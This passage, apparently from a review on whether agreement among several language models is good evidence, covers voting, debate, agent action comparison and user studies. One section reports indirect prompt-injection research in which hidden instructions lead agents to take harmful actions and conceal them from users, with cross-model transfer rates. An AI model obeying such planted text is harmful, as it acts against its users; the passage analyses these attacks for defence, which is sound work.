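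These figures don't show which kind of agreement is better evidence, because each method accepted a different set of answers. A fair comparison would count each method's errors when both accept the same number of answers. The Claude models also did much worse on GPQA than such models usually do, so the rates may not apply to normal use. As in the larger surveys, models from different companies shared errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 10 of them, about twice as many as expected from their preferences for certain answer letters. All four models were wrong on 6 of the 46 questions.

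### Beating the best member

Larger comparisons confirm that a plain vote rarely improves much on the best model in the panel. *From Small to Large* (2026) put medical questions to twelve models. The majority answer was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.3% for the best model alone, and the vote cost 10.2 times as much. The best possible committee, four models chosen after the results were known, reached only 89.4%, at 3.1 times the cost.

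*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) tested many panels of three models. In every panel, at least one other model correctly answered questions that the best model missed, but the majority vote beat the best model in only 10% of panels. This comparison favours the single model, because the researchers chose the best one after seeing all the results. When they chose it using half of the questions and tested it on the other half, as an owner would have to, the vote beat it in 19% of panels.

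When models differ in accuracy, the majority can be right less often than the best model, even if the models don't share errors. Suppose one model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and two others on 70%, with independent errors. The majority is right only 86.8% of the time, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the best one when it is right. If the weaker models were each right 80% of the time, the majority would be right 92.8% of the time.

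Weighting the votes can correct for this. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* proves that if the errors are independent, the best weight for a model with accuracy p is log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time. With natural logarithms, the best model gets a weight of 2.20 and the others get 0.85 each. The two weaker models have a combined weight of 1.70, so they cannot outvote the best one. If they were each right 80% of the time, their combined weight would be 2.77, which is enough to outvote it.

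*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) found a similar pattern in 767,520 answers to multiple-choice questions and in a forensic task for agents. Weighting models equally worked well when they had similar accuracy and made different mistakes. In the forensic task, where accuracy varied widely, combining the two most accurate models helped only when one of them had a small weight, between 1/12 and 1/6. To set such weights, an owner needs to know each model's accuracy, which usually means testing it on questions with known answers.

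### Training a program to choose

If an owner has questions with known answers, a program can learn more from them than a single weight for each model. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) trained several programs to choose among the answers of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. The questions covered school mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, with about 3,200 for training and validation and 800 for testing.

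For each answer, the programs received measures of its similarity to the others, its length, the model's confidence, scores for the quality of its reasoning, and the model's past accuracy. The most successful program was a graph neural network, which links answers with similar meanings and learns how much each link should count. The table gives the average accuracy over the four subjects.

| Method | Known answers used to choose | Accuracy |
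|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three models | No | 52.2% |
| Majority of five answers from Llama-3-8B | No | 54.6% |
| Best single model for each subject | Yes | 55.6% |
| Decision trees without the similarity measures | Yes | 54.0% |
| Decision trees with only the similarity measures | Yes | 56.2% |
| Decision trees with all measures | Yes | 59.1% |
| Graph neural network | Yes | 60.3% |

Agreement was useful only in combination with other evidence. A program given only the similarity of the answers did barely better than the best single model. Adding information about each model and its reasoning raised accuracy by another three points. On questions that offered a non-committal option such as "I don't know", the graph network chose a plausible falsehood 26% of the time, compared with 36% for the vote.

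The result needs replication. The gain over the best single model is about 37 of the 800 test questions. Kallem reports sampling 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which has only 817, and some of the examples describe more models than the three in the experiment. Kallem acknowledges that the program may also do worse on unfamiliar tasks and needs retraining when a model changes.

A plain vote avoids those problems. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) uses one to combine three online shopping models because it needs no extra labelled data, gives every model the same visible weight and can't overfit. When all three models disagree, the system averages their probabilities, whereas Kallem's majority vote picked an answer at random. A better tie-breaking rule might have narrowed the gap between Kallem's vote and the trained programs.

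### Labelling cells

Biologists can measure which genes are active in thousands of individual cells. Software groups similar cells into clusters, and someone then has to label each cluster with its cell type. Yang, Zhang and Chen (2026) report in *Communications Biology* that consensus among language models substantially improves the accuracy of these labels.

In their software, mLLMCelltype, each model first uses a cluster's most distinctive genes to label it independently (Yang, 2026, *Consensus Annotation Principles*). If at least half of the models agree, the software uses the most common label. Otherwise, a single model, typically Claude, weighs the evidence and objections for each proposed label and decides. The process needs no labelled reference data, but any gain in accuracy could come from this second step as well as from the vote.

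The software also reports how many models agreed. mLLMCelltype's *Why Choose Consensus?* calls labels with more than 80% agreement reliable, recommends reviewing those with 50% to 80%, and advises expert validation below 50%. With three models, only a unanimous label counts as reliable, and only a three-way split leads to a discussion. If two of the three agreed on a wrong label, it would therefore stand unless a person followed the advice to review it.

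Yang argues that models are unlikely to invent the same wrong label independently. The surveys of shared errors give reason to doubt this, particularly when two cell types have similar genes, so the 80% threshold needs testing against expert labels for each tissue. A different system, *CellTypeAI*, gained little from combining answers to a repeated prompt, and its accuracy showed no clear relationship to the number of repeats. Repeating a prompt is a different method from comparing several models, so this finding doesn't contradict the result for several models.

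### Estimating weights and prices

Numerical estimates can be combined without a majority, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Talebirad and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-11B to estimate people's weights, the weights of small objects and the prices of Amazon products from photographs, with 100 items in each set. They took the median (middle) of the three guesses, without using labelled data to combine them or having the models discuss their answers.

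On average, the median was closer to the truth than 68% of individual guesses. Some of that advantage is arithmetic. On the price task, where each model guessed only once, the median was the middle of three guesses. Because it lay between the other two, it could never be the furthest from the truth, so its rank was always at least average.

Beating the best single model is again a harder test. According to the paper's summary, the combined estimate outperformed any single model, but in the detailed results individual models sometimes had lower error. The median is better supported as a safe choice for an owner who doesn't know which model to use, since no one model was best on every task. Taking many guesses from one model brought only a small improvement at a higher cost.

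The median works best when the models err in different directions. In one example, Llama overestimated a person's weight while the other two models underestimated it. Adding information to the prompt can also improve estimates more than a better averaging method does. Adding the product's title reduced the average price error from 88% to 45% of the true price, but adding a person's height or an object's dimensions brought no statistically significant improvement.

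### Agreement without known answers

Some researchers measure agreement on questions without independently verified answers. In *Collective Reasoning Among LLMs* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2025), four models took turns writing roughly 100 advanced probability questions, and the other three answered them. All three chose the same option on 74% of Gemini's questions but only 50% of Llama's.

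The paper also reports a "reliability" of 67% to 88%, which is how often the majority matched the answer of the model that wrote the question. A mistake shared by the majority and that model would count as reliable. At least two models agreed on 90% to 100% of the questions, but at least two of three models would agree 62.5% of the time if they guessed at random among four options.

The study's test for chance agreement doesn't solve this problem. It checks whether the models chose A, B, C and D equally often, not whether they chose the same letter on the same question. Models that agreed perfectly could fail the test if the right answers were spread evenly across the four letters, and models that guessed independently could pass it if they all chose C more often than the other letters.

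Disagreement between the models can set a minimum error rate even when the right answers aren't known. If each question has one right answer, a two-to-one split means that at least one of the three models is wrong, and a three-way split means at least two are. The models' average error rate was therefore at least 20% on Llama's questions and at least 9% on Claude's. The true rates could be higher, because unanimous answers could also be wrong.

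### When a vote is likely to work

A plain vote is most likely to be correct when the models are similarly accurate, usually have enough information to answer, and make different mistakes. It helps if a task has many possible wrong answers, as long as none of them is especially likely. Reading a meter number from a photograph could meet these conditions. A question about a tenant's rights might not, if the law recently changed and every model was trained on the old rule.

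In that case, putting the current law in the prompt will probably help more than adding models. If one model is clearly better than the rest, the owner should use it alone or give the others less weight. With a few thousand checked replies, the agency could train a program to choose between the models. When an external check exists, such as a calculator for a rent total, the agent should run it even if every model agrees.

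## Experiments with agents: shared inputs, discussion and many steps

Putting the current law in the prompt helps only if the text is correct. Agents work largely from text that other people wrote, such as emails, search results and scanned contracts. If the letting agency's file contains a forged amendment, every model on the panel reads it, and matching answers show only that the models interpreted it the same way.

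### False documents

Agents often search for passages that bear on a question and add them to the prompt. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) tested what happens when some of those passages are false. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 questions about common misconceptions, first without passages and then with three. Without passages, GPT-4o got 74 right and Llama got 49. The table shows how often each model, once given passages, got wrong the questions it had first answered correctly.

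| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 42% |
| One | 42% | 48% |
| Two | 46% | 58% |
| Three | 57% | 56% |

Both models lost many correct answers even when all the passages came from Wikipedia, so three false passages added only about 19 points to the loss for GPT-4o and 15 for Llama. The false passages also made the wrong answers sound more certain. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each wrong answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite), and the average was about 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with none. Since the scale stops at 2, the wrong answers based only on Wikipedia must have averaged about 0.4 or less, so most of them were hedged. A reader would have had some warning of those errors but little warning of the ones made with three false passages. The study did not measure how often the two models gave the same wrong answer.

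False text may be more misleading when it looks official. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave 20 models 3.4 million prompts containing fabricated medical information. (Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives the figures as nine models and more than a million prompts.) Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted mistakes in realistic hospital discharge notes more often than mistakes in social media conversations. A forged amendment on the landlord's letterhead would be more misleading for the same reason.

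### Malicious instructions

An attacker can also hide instructions in an email, file or web page that an agent will read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried this on 13 models from nine developers. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out a harmful action and did not reveal it in its reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for, so the researchers treat these rates as an upper limit for attacks of this type.

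For a panel, it matters more whether one malicious text misleads several models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model and found that an attack's success depended on which model it had first worked on. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Opus. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time. If an attack can succeed on Opus, switching to another developer's model may protect the user little better than running Opus again.

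*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) also found that how often an attack transfers to other models depends on which model it first misled. Malicious inputs that misled GPT-5 also misled the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that misled DeepSeek-R1.

It therefore makes sense to include at least one robust model in a panel. If an attack works only on the weaker models, the robust one will disagree and the agent can stop. If the attack works on the robust model, the others will probably be misled too. Suppose two other models are each misled by 60% of the attacks that work on the robust model. Between 20% and 60% of those attacks then mislead all three, depending on how much the two models' failures overlap. The misled models will also tend to choose the same wrong action, because the attacker chose it, so m in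 the earlier formula for agreement between two models is close to 1.

A model that resists an attack may still fail at its task. In *INFUSE* (2026), malicious content compromised 19.6% of runs on average. Among the models the paper highlights, the rate ranged from 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But Haiku's task success fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when the content was present. A panel could therefore contain one agent that has done something harmful and another that has not finished its task, and a comparison should refer that difference to a person.

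### Choosing an answer by debate

Bandara and colleagues don't let their models see one another's answers, but other systems let models read and criticise each other's answers. This can correct mistakes, as it did in EAGLE, where models exchanged visual evidence. It also makes agreement harder to interpret, because if every discussion ends in a unanimous answer, agreement doesn't help to tell right answers from wrong ones.

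Kaushal and Singh (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tested whether such procedures choose better answers. Five models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo) each drafted answers to 270 questions. The researchers compared three "deliberation" procedures with a simple baseline in which GPT-4o reads all five drafts and picks the best, and they repeated the experiment three times.

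| Method | How it chooses a draft | Win rate | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice (baseline) | GPT-4o compares all five | 82.5% | 6,400 |
| Debate | An agent defends each draft, then GPT-4o picks the winner | 13.8% | 15,884 |
| Blind ranking | GPT-4o-mini ranks the drafts without knowing who wrote them | 3.2% | 6,323 |
| Scoring | GPT-4o-mini scores each draft on several criteria | 0.6% | 8,346 |

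Debate did no better on hard questions or when the drafts differed most. In the latter cases, direct choice won 71.3% of the time and debate won 15.1%.

The margin is less impressive than it looks. GPT-4o made the baseline's choice and also judged which method had produced the better answer, so it was likely to prefer the draft it had already picked. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the answers, it agreed with GPT-4o 68% of the time. The benchmark has reference answers, but the paper doesn't report how many of each method's answers were correct. Kaushal and Singh say the judge compared the baseline with one other method at a time, but the four win rates add up to 100%, as they would if the judge had picked one winner from all four methods each time.

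Only the debate involved discussion, since ranking and scoring each used a single model to assess the drafts. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about discussion in general, but it does show that a debate can use two and a half times as many tokens without producing an answer the judge prefers.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found more mixed results when it compared a debate, a vote among three answers and a single answer, giving each method the same limit of 960 generated tokens. For a Llama model, debate was best on questions that combine several facts, and voting was best on school mathematics. For a Ministral model, voting was best on the factual questions and a single answer was best on the mathematics. An owner would have to test the methods on the agency's own letters to know which to use.

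### Populations that come to believe false claims

Discussion can also lead to confident agreement on a false claim. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, studied how this happens in eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The 45 test claims included 15 true statements, 15 popular misconceptions and 15 open questions. In each exchange, the prompt made it appear that the model had already given a probability that the claim was true, and then presented another agent's probability. Dhayalkar measured the model's new belief from the probabilities it assigned to each possible two-digit answer, and calculated the other agent's influence as

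λ = (new belief − old belief) / (other agent's belief − old belief)

Suppose the model's initial estimate is 50% and the other agent's estimate is 80%. If the model moves to 65%, λ is 0.5. If it moves to 40%, away from the other agent's estimate, λ is −0.33.

Traditional theories of consensus assume that people average their beliefs, which keeps λ between 0 and 1. They also assume that an exchange leaves the group's average belief unchanged, so the final consensus depends on where the group began. Across 73,080 measurements, the models broke both assumptions. When the two beliefs were at least 30 points apart, between 5% and 24% of the updates went in the wrong direction, depending on the model. Many exchanges also shifted the average. If each round raises the average by two points, a group that starts at 30% reaches 90% after 30 rounds, even if nobody has offered any evidence.

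Dhayalkar then simulated populations of 10,000 agents that followed each model's measured behaviour for 30 rounds. Populations based on four of the eight models ended up believing the false claims. Among these four, this happened in 83% of the simulations for Qwen2.5-7B and 88% for Gemma-3-4B. In smaller experiments with 12 actual copies of a model, average belief in false claims finished at 73% for Qwen2.5-7B, 79% for Gemma-3-4B and 14% for Llama-3.1-8B.

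Model size did not determine the outcome, since Qwen2.5-3B rejected the false claims that the larger Qwen2.5-7B accepted, though the smaller model's populations also came to doubt a true one. The pattern of connections between agents made little difference. In the experiments with real copies, changing it moved the final belief in false claims by at most 11 points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82.

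These models are far smaller than the ones many commercial agents use, and each population consisted of copies of one model. The results therefore don't show how a panel of different models would behave, or whether frontier models drift in the same way. But they give an agent's owner a reason to save each model's answer before discussion begins, because the final answers may agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Dhayalkar also suggests testing how a model's beliefs shift on known falsehoods before putting it in a group.

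### What to compare when agents act

So far, each model has produced an answer that the agent could compare with the others, but an agent that carries out a task in steps produces much more than a single answer.

| What to compare | Example at the letting agency | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Find the amendment, then draft a reply" | The agent may do something else |
| Tool call | A search of the tenant's file for "notice" | Different searches can find the same clause |
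| Resulting state | The tenant's record now says 60 days | The action has already happened, unless the agent works on a copy |
| Final output | The reply to the tenant | Harmful actions along the way may not show |

Two agents can take different routes to the same correct result. One might open the amendment immediately, while another reads the agreement and follows a reference to it. After the first step, the agents have different information, so there is little point in comparing their fourth steps. A system could avoid this by giving every model the same history before each step and comparing only their next actions. But any mistake in that history would then become another shared input.

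Even calls to the same tool are hard to compare. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a study of when agents ask for permission, checked whether their tool calls matched an intended action. A program that required every argument to match accepted 600 of 1,011 calls (59%), while one that allowed for differences in format accepted 89%. Two reviewers who examined a sample without knowing which model had made each call estimated that 94% and 96% carried out the intended action. Exact matching would therefore have raised a false alarm on roughly a third of the calls. Six calls in the sample did differ in substance, doing something narrower or safer than intended, and both reviewers noticed all six.

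Using a language model to compare actions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), GPT-4.1 labelled all 695 pairs of calls to different tools as contradictions, along with 94% of the pairs that used the same tool with different arguments. Manual checks of 30 pairs largely supported its judgement that the calls did different things, but two such calls can both be useful steps towards the same goal.

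Comparing the resulting state avoids many of these false alarms. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) judges a run by its changes to a database and by whether it met the task's requirements, so the order of the steps need not matter. An agent could use this method before acting if it had a copy of the database to test its actions on. There is no such copy of a tenant's inbox, so the agent would have to compare draft emails before sending one.

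### How false alarms add up

A low false alarm rate at each step can still add up to a high rate over a long run. Suppose a comparison wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and the false alarms are independent. A sound run of ten steps then has a 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 chance of passing without a flag, so the comparison flags about 40% of such runs. The next table gives the share of sound runs flagged for other rates and lengths.

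| False alarm rate per step | Sound runs flagged, 10 steps | Sound runs flagged, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |

Suppose 10 of 100 ten-step runs are faulty, and the comparison that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps catches all 10. It also flags 36 of the 90 sound runs, so only 10 of its 46 warnings point to a real fault. A staff member who checked every warning would soon be tempted to stop reading carefully.

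GPT-4.1 labeled 2.3% of identical tool calls as contradictions. If its mistakes were independent, it would find at least one contradiction in 21% of ten-step runs in which two agents had done the same thing.

False alarms are unlikely to be fully independent, because a task with many valid routes can cause several in one run. If they all fell in the same runs, the 5% comparison would flag only 5% of sound ten-step runs. If no run had more than one, it would flag 50%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence among agents' actual errors. In a simulated household task, agents were more likely to get a step right if all their earlier steps had been right. The paper also proves that accurate confidence scores for each step don't guarantee an accurate score for the whole run. An owner should therefore measure the false alarm rate on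 complete runs.

### Differences between runs of one agent

An agent can take different actions on the same question even when the model stays the same. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 questions that required searching for documents, and ran each question ten times. The models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per question. A single difference between two models may therefore be due only to this variation.

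More variation still went with lower accuracy. A model's most common answer was right on 82% to 87% of the questions where it used at most two sequences, and on 41% to 65% of those where it used four or more. Difficulty explained part of this gap, since hard questions led to both more sequences and more mistakes.

Voting among three runs raised accuracy by at most two points, because an agent that starts badly often ends up with the same wrong answer each time. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed worked better for three of the models, raising their accuracy to 87% or 88%, but they then answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. For Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy rose by only about one point, to 73%.

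*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) found that random variation can also exaggerate the benefit of using several models. On a benchmark of software repairs, some model in a group often solved a problem that the best single model missed, but this gain was no larger than random variation alone would produce. In a pilot with repeated runs, the same model often solved a problem on one attempt and failed on another. Some of the apparent benefit of a second model might therefore come from trying again.

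### Four agents checking code

Only a few studies directly compare the actions of agents based on different models. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), one of the most detailed, analysed agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The agents had to decide which of 2,737 security scanner warnings pointed to real flaws in code. Each agent could read files and search the code for up to 20 steps.

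All four agents were wrong on 574 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors had been independent. Almost half of those warnings came from one code repository whose reference labels look doubtful. Without that repository, all four were wrong on 309 warnings, still nearly five times the expected 65. Because there were only two possible verdicts, the agents agreed whenever all four were wrong, so accepting every unanimous verdict would have produced errors on about 16% of the remaining warnings. The agents did this task badly, however. According to the labels, 89% of the warnings were false alarms, yet each agent judged roughly half or more of them to be real flaws.

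Dar also measured how similar the agents' investigations were, based on how often they took each kind of action. Two models investigating the same warning had an average similarity of 0.58. One model investigating two different warnings had a similarity of 0.29, so the task affected the agents' actions more than the model did.

Pairs of agents that reached opposite verdicts had investigated almost as similarly as pairs that agreed, with a difference in similarity of just 0.022. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order, then disagreed about whether the code was dangerous. On this task, comparing the kinds of steps the agents took would have missed most of the disagreement in their final verdicts.

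### Different thresholds for acting

Agents may also disagree because one requires more certainty before acting. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) measured when models decide themselves and when they refer the decision to someone else. The thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, two models from the same family, differed by 38 percentage points. If one agent sends the tenant's reply and another asks staff to check it, they may well be equally uncertain about the notice period.

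A model's judgement of an action can also differ from its behaviour. When Pochampally showed Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite a proposed action, the model chose to ask the user for permission in 47.5% of cases. When it carried out the same tasks with tools, it ended by asking in only 4.2%. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but all ten models asked less often when they acted. A panel that votes on a proposed action may therefore appear more cautious than its members would be if they carried out the task themselves.

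None of these studies tested whether disagreement between different models about the next action predicts that a run will fail. A direct test would run every model several times on tasks with known outcomes, then check whether disagreement between models predicts failure better than disagreement between runs of one model at the same cost.

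## Products and user studies: what readers do with disagreement

A disagreement between models is useful only if it leads to some action, and often a person has to take that action. The dentist has to look at the lower jaw again, and the letting agency's staff have to open the amendment. Microsoft and Perplexity, a company that runs an AI search engine, now offer products that leave it to the user to act on disagreements. Finding out whether people make better decisions after seeing models disagree takes experiments with readers, because benchmark scores don't measure this.

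### Two products called Model Council

Microsoft's Model Council is part of Researcher, an agent that writes reports from the web and a user's work files. Microsoft says Researcher sends the same question to a GPT model from OpenAI and a Claude model from Anthropic at the same time, then gives the user the complete report from each. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a post by a Microsoft employee (gauravanand, 2026), describes a third model, the judge, that compares the reports and summarizes where they agree, where they differ in magnitude, framing or interpretation, and which findings appear in only one.

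With only two reports, this design has no majority that could outvote a correct minority. The user also keeps both originals, so they can catch a judge that misreports one of them, as the consolidator did in the radio example, but they have to read two long reports to do it.

Users must select Council to see separate reports from GPT and Claude. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, if an organisation allows Anthropic's models, the default is Critique, in which GPT drafts a report, Claude checks and improves it, and the user receives one finished text. Both features require membership of Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme. On 4 August 2026, Microsoft (2026) still listed Council as in development on its product roadmap and had moved general availability from July to December.

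The announcement gives test results for Critique but not for Council. On DRACO, a set of 100 complex research tasks, Critique scored 2.58 points higher for factual accuracy than Researcher with a single model, as graded by GPT-5.2. The announcement has no data on the decisions people made with either feature. The roadmap describes Council as a way to make high-stakes decisions "with greater confidence", but that helps only if the decisions are right.

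Perplexity launched its own Model Council in February 2026. AiNews' *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models* describes a launch version that sends a question to three models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0. Another model compares their answers, resolves differences where it can, and writes one response that shows where the models agree and differ. At launch, only Max subscribers could use it, and only on the web.

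For the tenant's letter, Microsoft's design would give a staff member one report with a notice period of 30 days and another with 60. Perplexity's combining model might choose one notice period itself, and the staff member would depend on how clearly it reported the difference.

AiNews suggests that users can move faster when the models agree and should investigate when they differ. Investigating disagreement is sound advice, but checking less when models agree is risky if they share errors. The reported case for Perplexity's Model Council rests on differences between models. According to Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026), Perplexity's internal data showed that performance varied increasingly between tasks such as coding and research. This is a reason to consult several models, but it doesn't show that people make better decisions after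 reading a combined answer.

### Four outcomes that can move separately

Trust is how capable or reliable a person believes a system to be, while reliance is whether they adopt its answer. Adopting a wrong answer is over-reliance, rejecting a right one is under-reliance, and appropriate reliance avoids both. Comprehension is whether the person understood the answers, and decision accuracy is whether their final choice is right. A staff member who sees two different notice periods might trust the agent less, understand both answers and still send the tenant the wrong one.

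Four sets of experiments cover different parts of how readers respond to disagreement. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) and *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) showed people several answers from one model. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one that surveyed correlated errors) showed one answer at a time and varied what came with it. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) added a second opinion to an AI model's recommendation.

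| Study | Participants | What they saw | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 252 | One to three passages from one model | Trust, comprehension |
| Swoopes and colleagues | 19 | One or ten answers from one model | Trust, workload, how human the model seemed |
| Kim and colleagues | 308 | One answer, with or without an explanation and sources | Reliance, accuracy, confidence |
| Lu and colleagues | 1,280 in three experiments | A recommendation, with or without a second opinion | Reliance, accuracy, time, confidence |

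None of these studies directly tested a panel of different models. Lu and colleagues came closest by telling some participants that the second opinion came from another AI model. People might give more weight to two rival companies' models than to one model that repeats itself, so the effects of a real panel could be larger or smaller than those below.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

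Kim and colleagues asked 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They chose questions with two possible answers that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. Participants read an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Theta was right half the time, but participants were not told this. They could open Theta's sources, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

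The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta, and their average confidence on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Theta's response | Same answer when Theta was right | Same answer when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was right | Confidence when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
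| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong, while sources led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Both made people more confident, even when Theta was wrong, so a product that makes users more confident may not make them more accurate.

The best version depends on how often the model is right. With Theta right half the time, sources alone led to the most correct decisions, 52.6%, compared with 51.5% for sources with an explanation. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, sources alone would lead to 69.2% correct decisions and sources with an explanation to 74.2%. Both figures are well below the 90% people would achieve by accepting every answer. People would probably learn to rely more on a better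 model, but an owner can't assume that a display tested with an unreliable model will suit a good one.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, the wrong response answers yes, then gives populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at only about half. When Theta was wrong, 83.3% of participants' answers matched its answer if the explanation was consistent, compared with 69.7% if it contained a contradiction. That is a useful reduction, but most participants' answers still matched the wrong one even when the explanation included evidence against it.

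This result is less secure than the others because the researchers did not add or remove the contradictions. They occurred naturally in the responses to three of the 12 questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference. A contradiction inside one response also shows that the explanation is faulty, which is different from leaving the reader to decide which of two conflicting models to believe.

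Sources help mainly the people who open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong and provided sources, participants who clicked on them were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Those who clicked also spent about twice as long on each question, and more careful people may simply have been more likely to click. Full reports from two models could have the same limitation if most users read only the summary.

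In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those. They then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or challenging the answer. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 tasks but became more confident in 19. One reason they gave was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer. Repetition can therefore raise a reader's confidence without adding evidence, and several models making the same error could have the same effect.

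### Several answers from one model

Swoopes and colleagues tested whether seeing the variation in a model's answers changes how people regard the model. Each of the 19 participants, almost all graduate students, considered one of four questions under three conditions: a single answer from GPT-4, ten answers, and ten answers with similar sentences highlighted in the same colour. Participants then completed questionnaires about workload, trust and how human the model seemed.

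The overall statistical test found no significant effect of the display on any of these. With 19 people split over four very different questions, the study could easily have missed a real effect, so repeated answers may still make a difference. The study also doesn't show whether people's own answers improved.

The interviews help to explain why an average might hide changes in trust, since the same display could lower one reader's trust and raise another's. One participant said that different answers would make them think "it has no idea what it's talking about". Another took the differences as a sign that the model knew more, because the answers gave more facts, "whether some of the facts are true or not". A third thought the variation seemed human. Participants who had asked for advice on work-life balance were more comfortable with variation.

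Agreement more predictably increased trust. One participant who kept getting the same main answer said they wouldn't even check Google. Another inferred that the model might be drawing on a reliable source or database. GPT-4 had correctly answered their question about the densities of Jupiter and Saturn, but the same reasoning would have led them to accept a wrong answer if the model had repeated it consistently.

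One of the paper's examples shows the danger of counting answers. The puzzle says that Keira, Clarissa and Olive are not related. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The puzzle asks which of them has an elder brother. It must be Clarissa, yet eight of the ten printed answers begin by naming Keira. A reader who only counted answers would therefore choose the wrong person and miss the contradictions in some of those eight, including two that go on to explain that Clarissa has the elder brother.

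Lee and colleagues measured comprehension as well as trust. Each of the 252 participants read one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then answered three questions about them. The correct passages named the United Kingdom and the incorrect ones Germany, with matching details about universities and research institutions. The researchers took the passages from ChatGPT and edited them so that only the intended differences remained.

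Showing people inconsistent passages lowered their opinion of the AI system but improved their comprehension, possibly because conflicts make people read more carefully. A company that judged this feature by user satisfaction might therefore remove it even though it helps people understand the text.

The benefit was greatest with two passages. Lee and colleagues also estimated that, as the model's accuracy rose, two passages did less damage to people's opinion of the system and improved comprehension more. Three passages lowered both. This favours Microsoft's pair of reports over a display of three full answers, though the evidence comes from one question and short passages.

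A third answer also makes conflict more common. When a question has two possible answers and three models split, two of the three pairs disagree. On average, three models will therefore disagree one and a half times as often as two, whether or not their errors are independent. If pairs of models conflict on 20% of an agency's letters, the three will split on 30%, and staff will have half again as many conflicts to read.

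### Why a second opinion may not improve decisions

Lu and colleagues measured decisions directly by asking people to judge whether film reviews of about 300 words were positive or negative. Participants saw an AI model's recommendation on every review, and in an experiment with 428 people, some also saw another person's judgement. These second opinions significantly reduced over-reliance on the AI model but increased under-reliance, especially when the second opinions often disagreed with the model. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. People took longer with second opinions and were more confident in their correct decisions.

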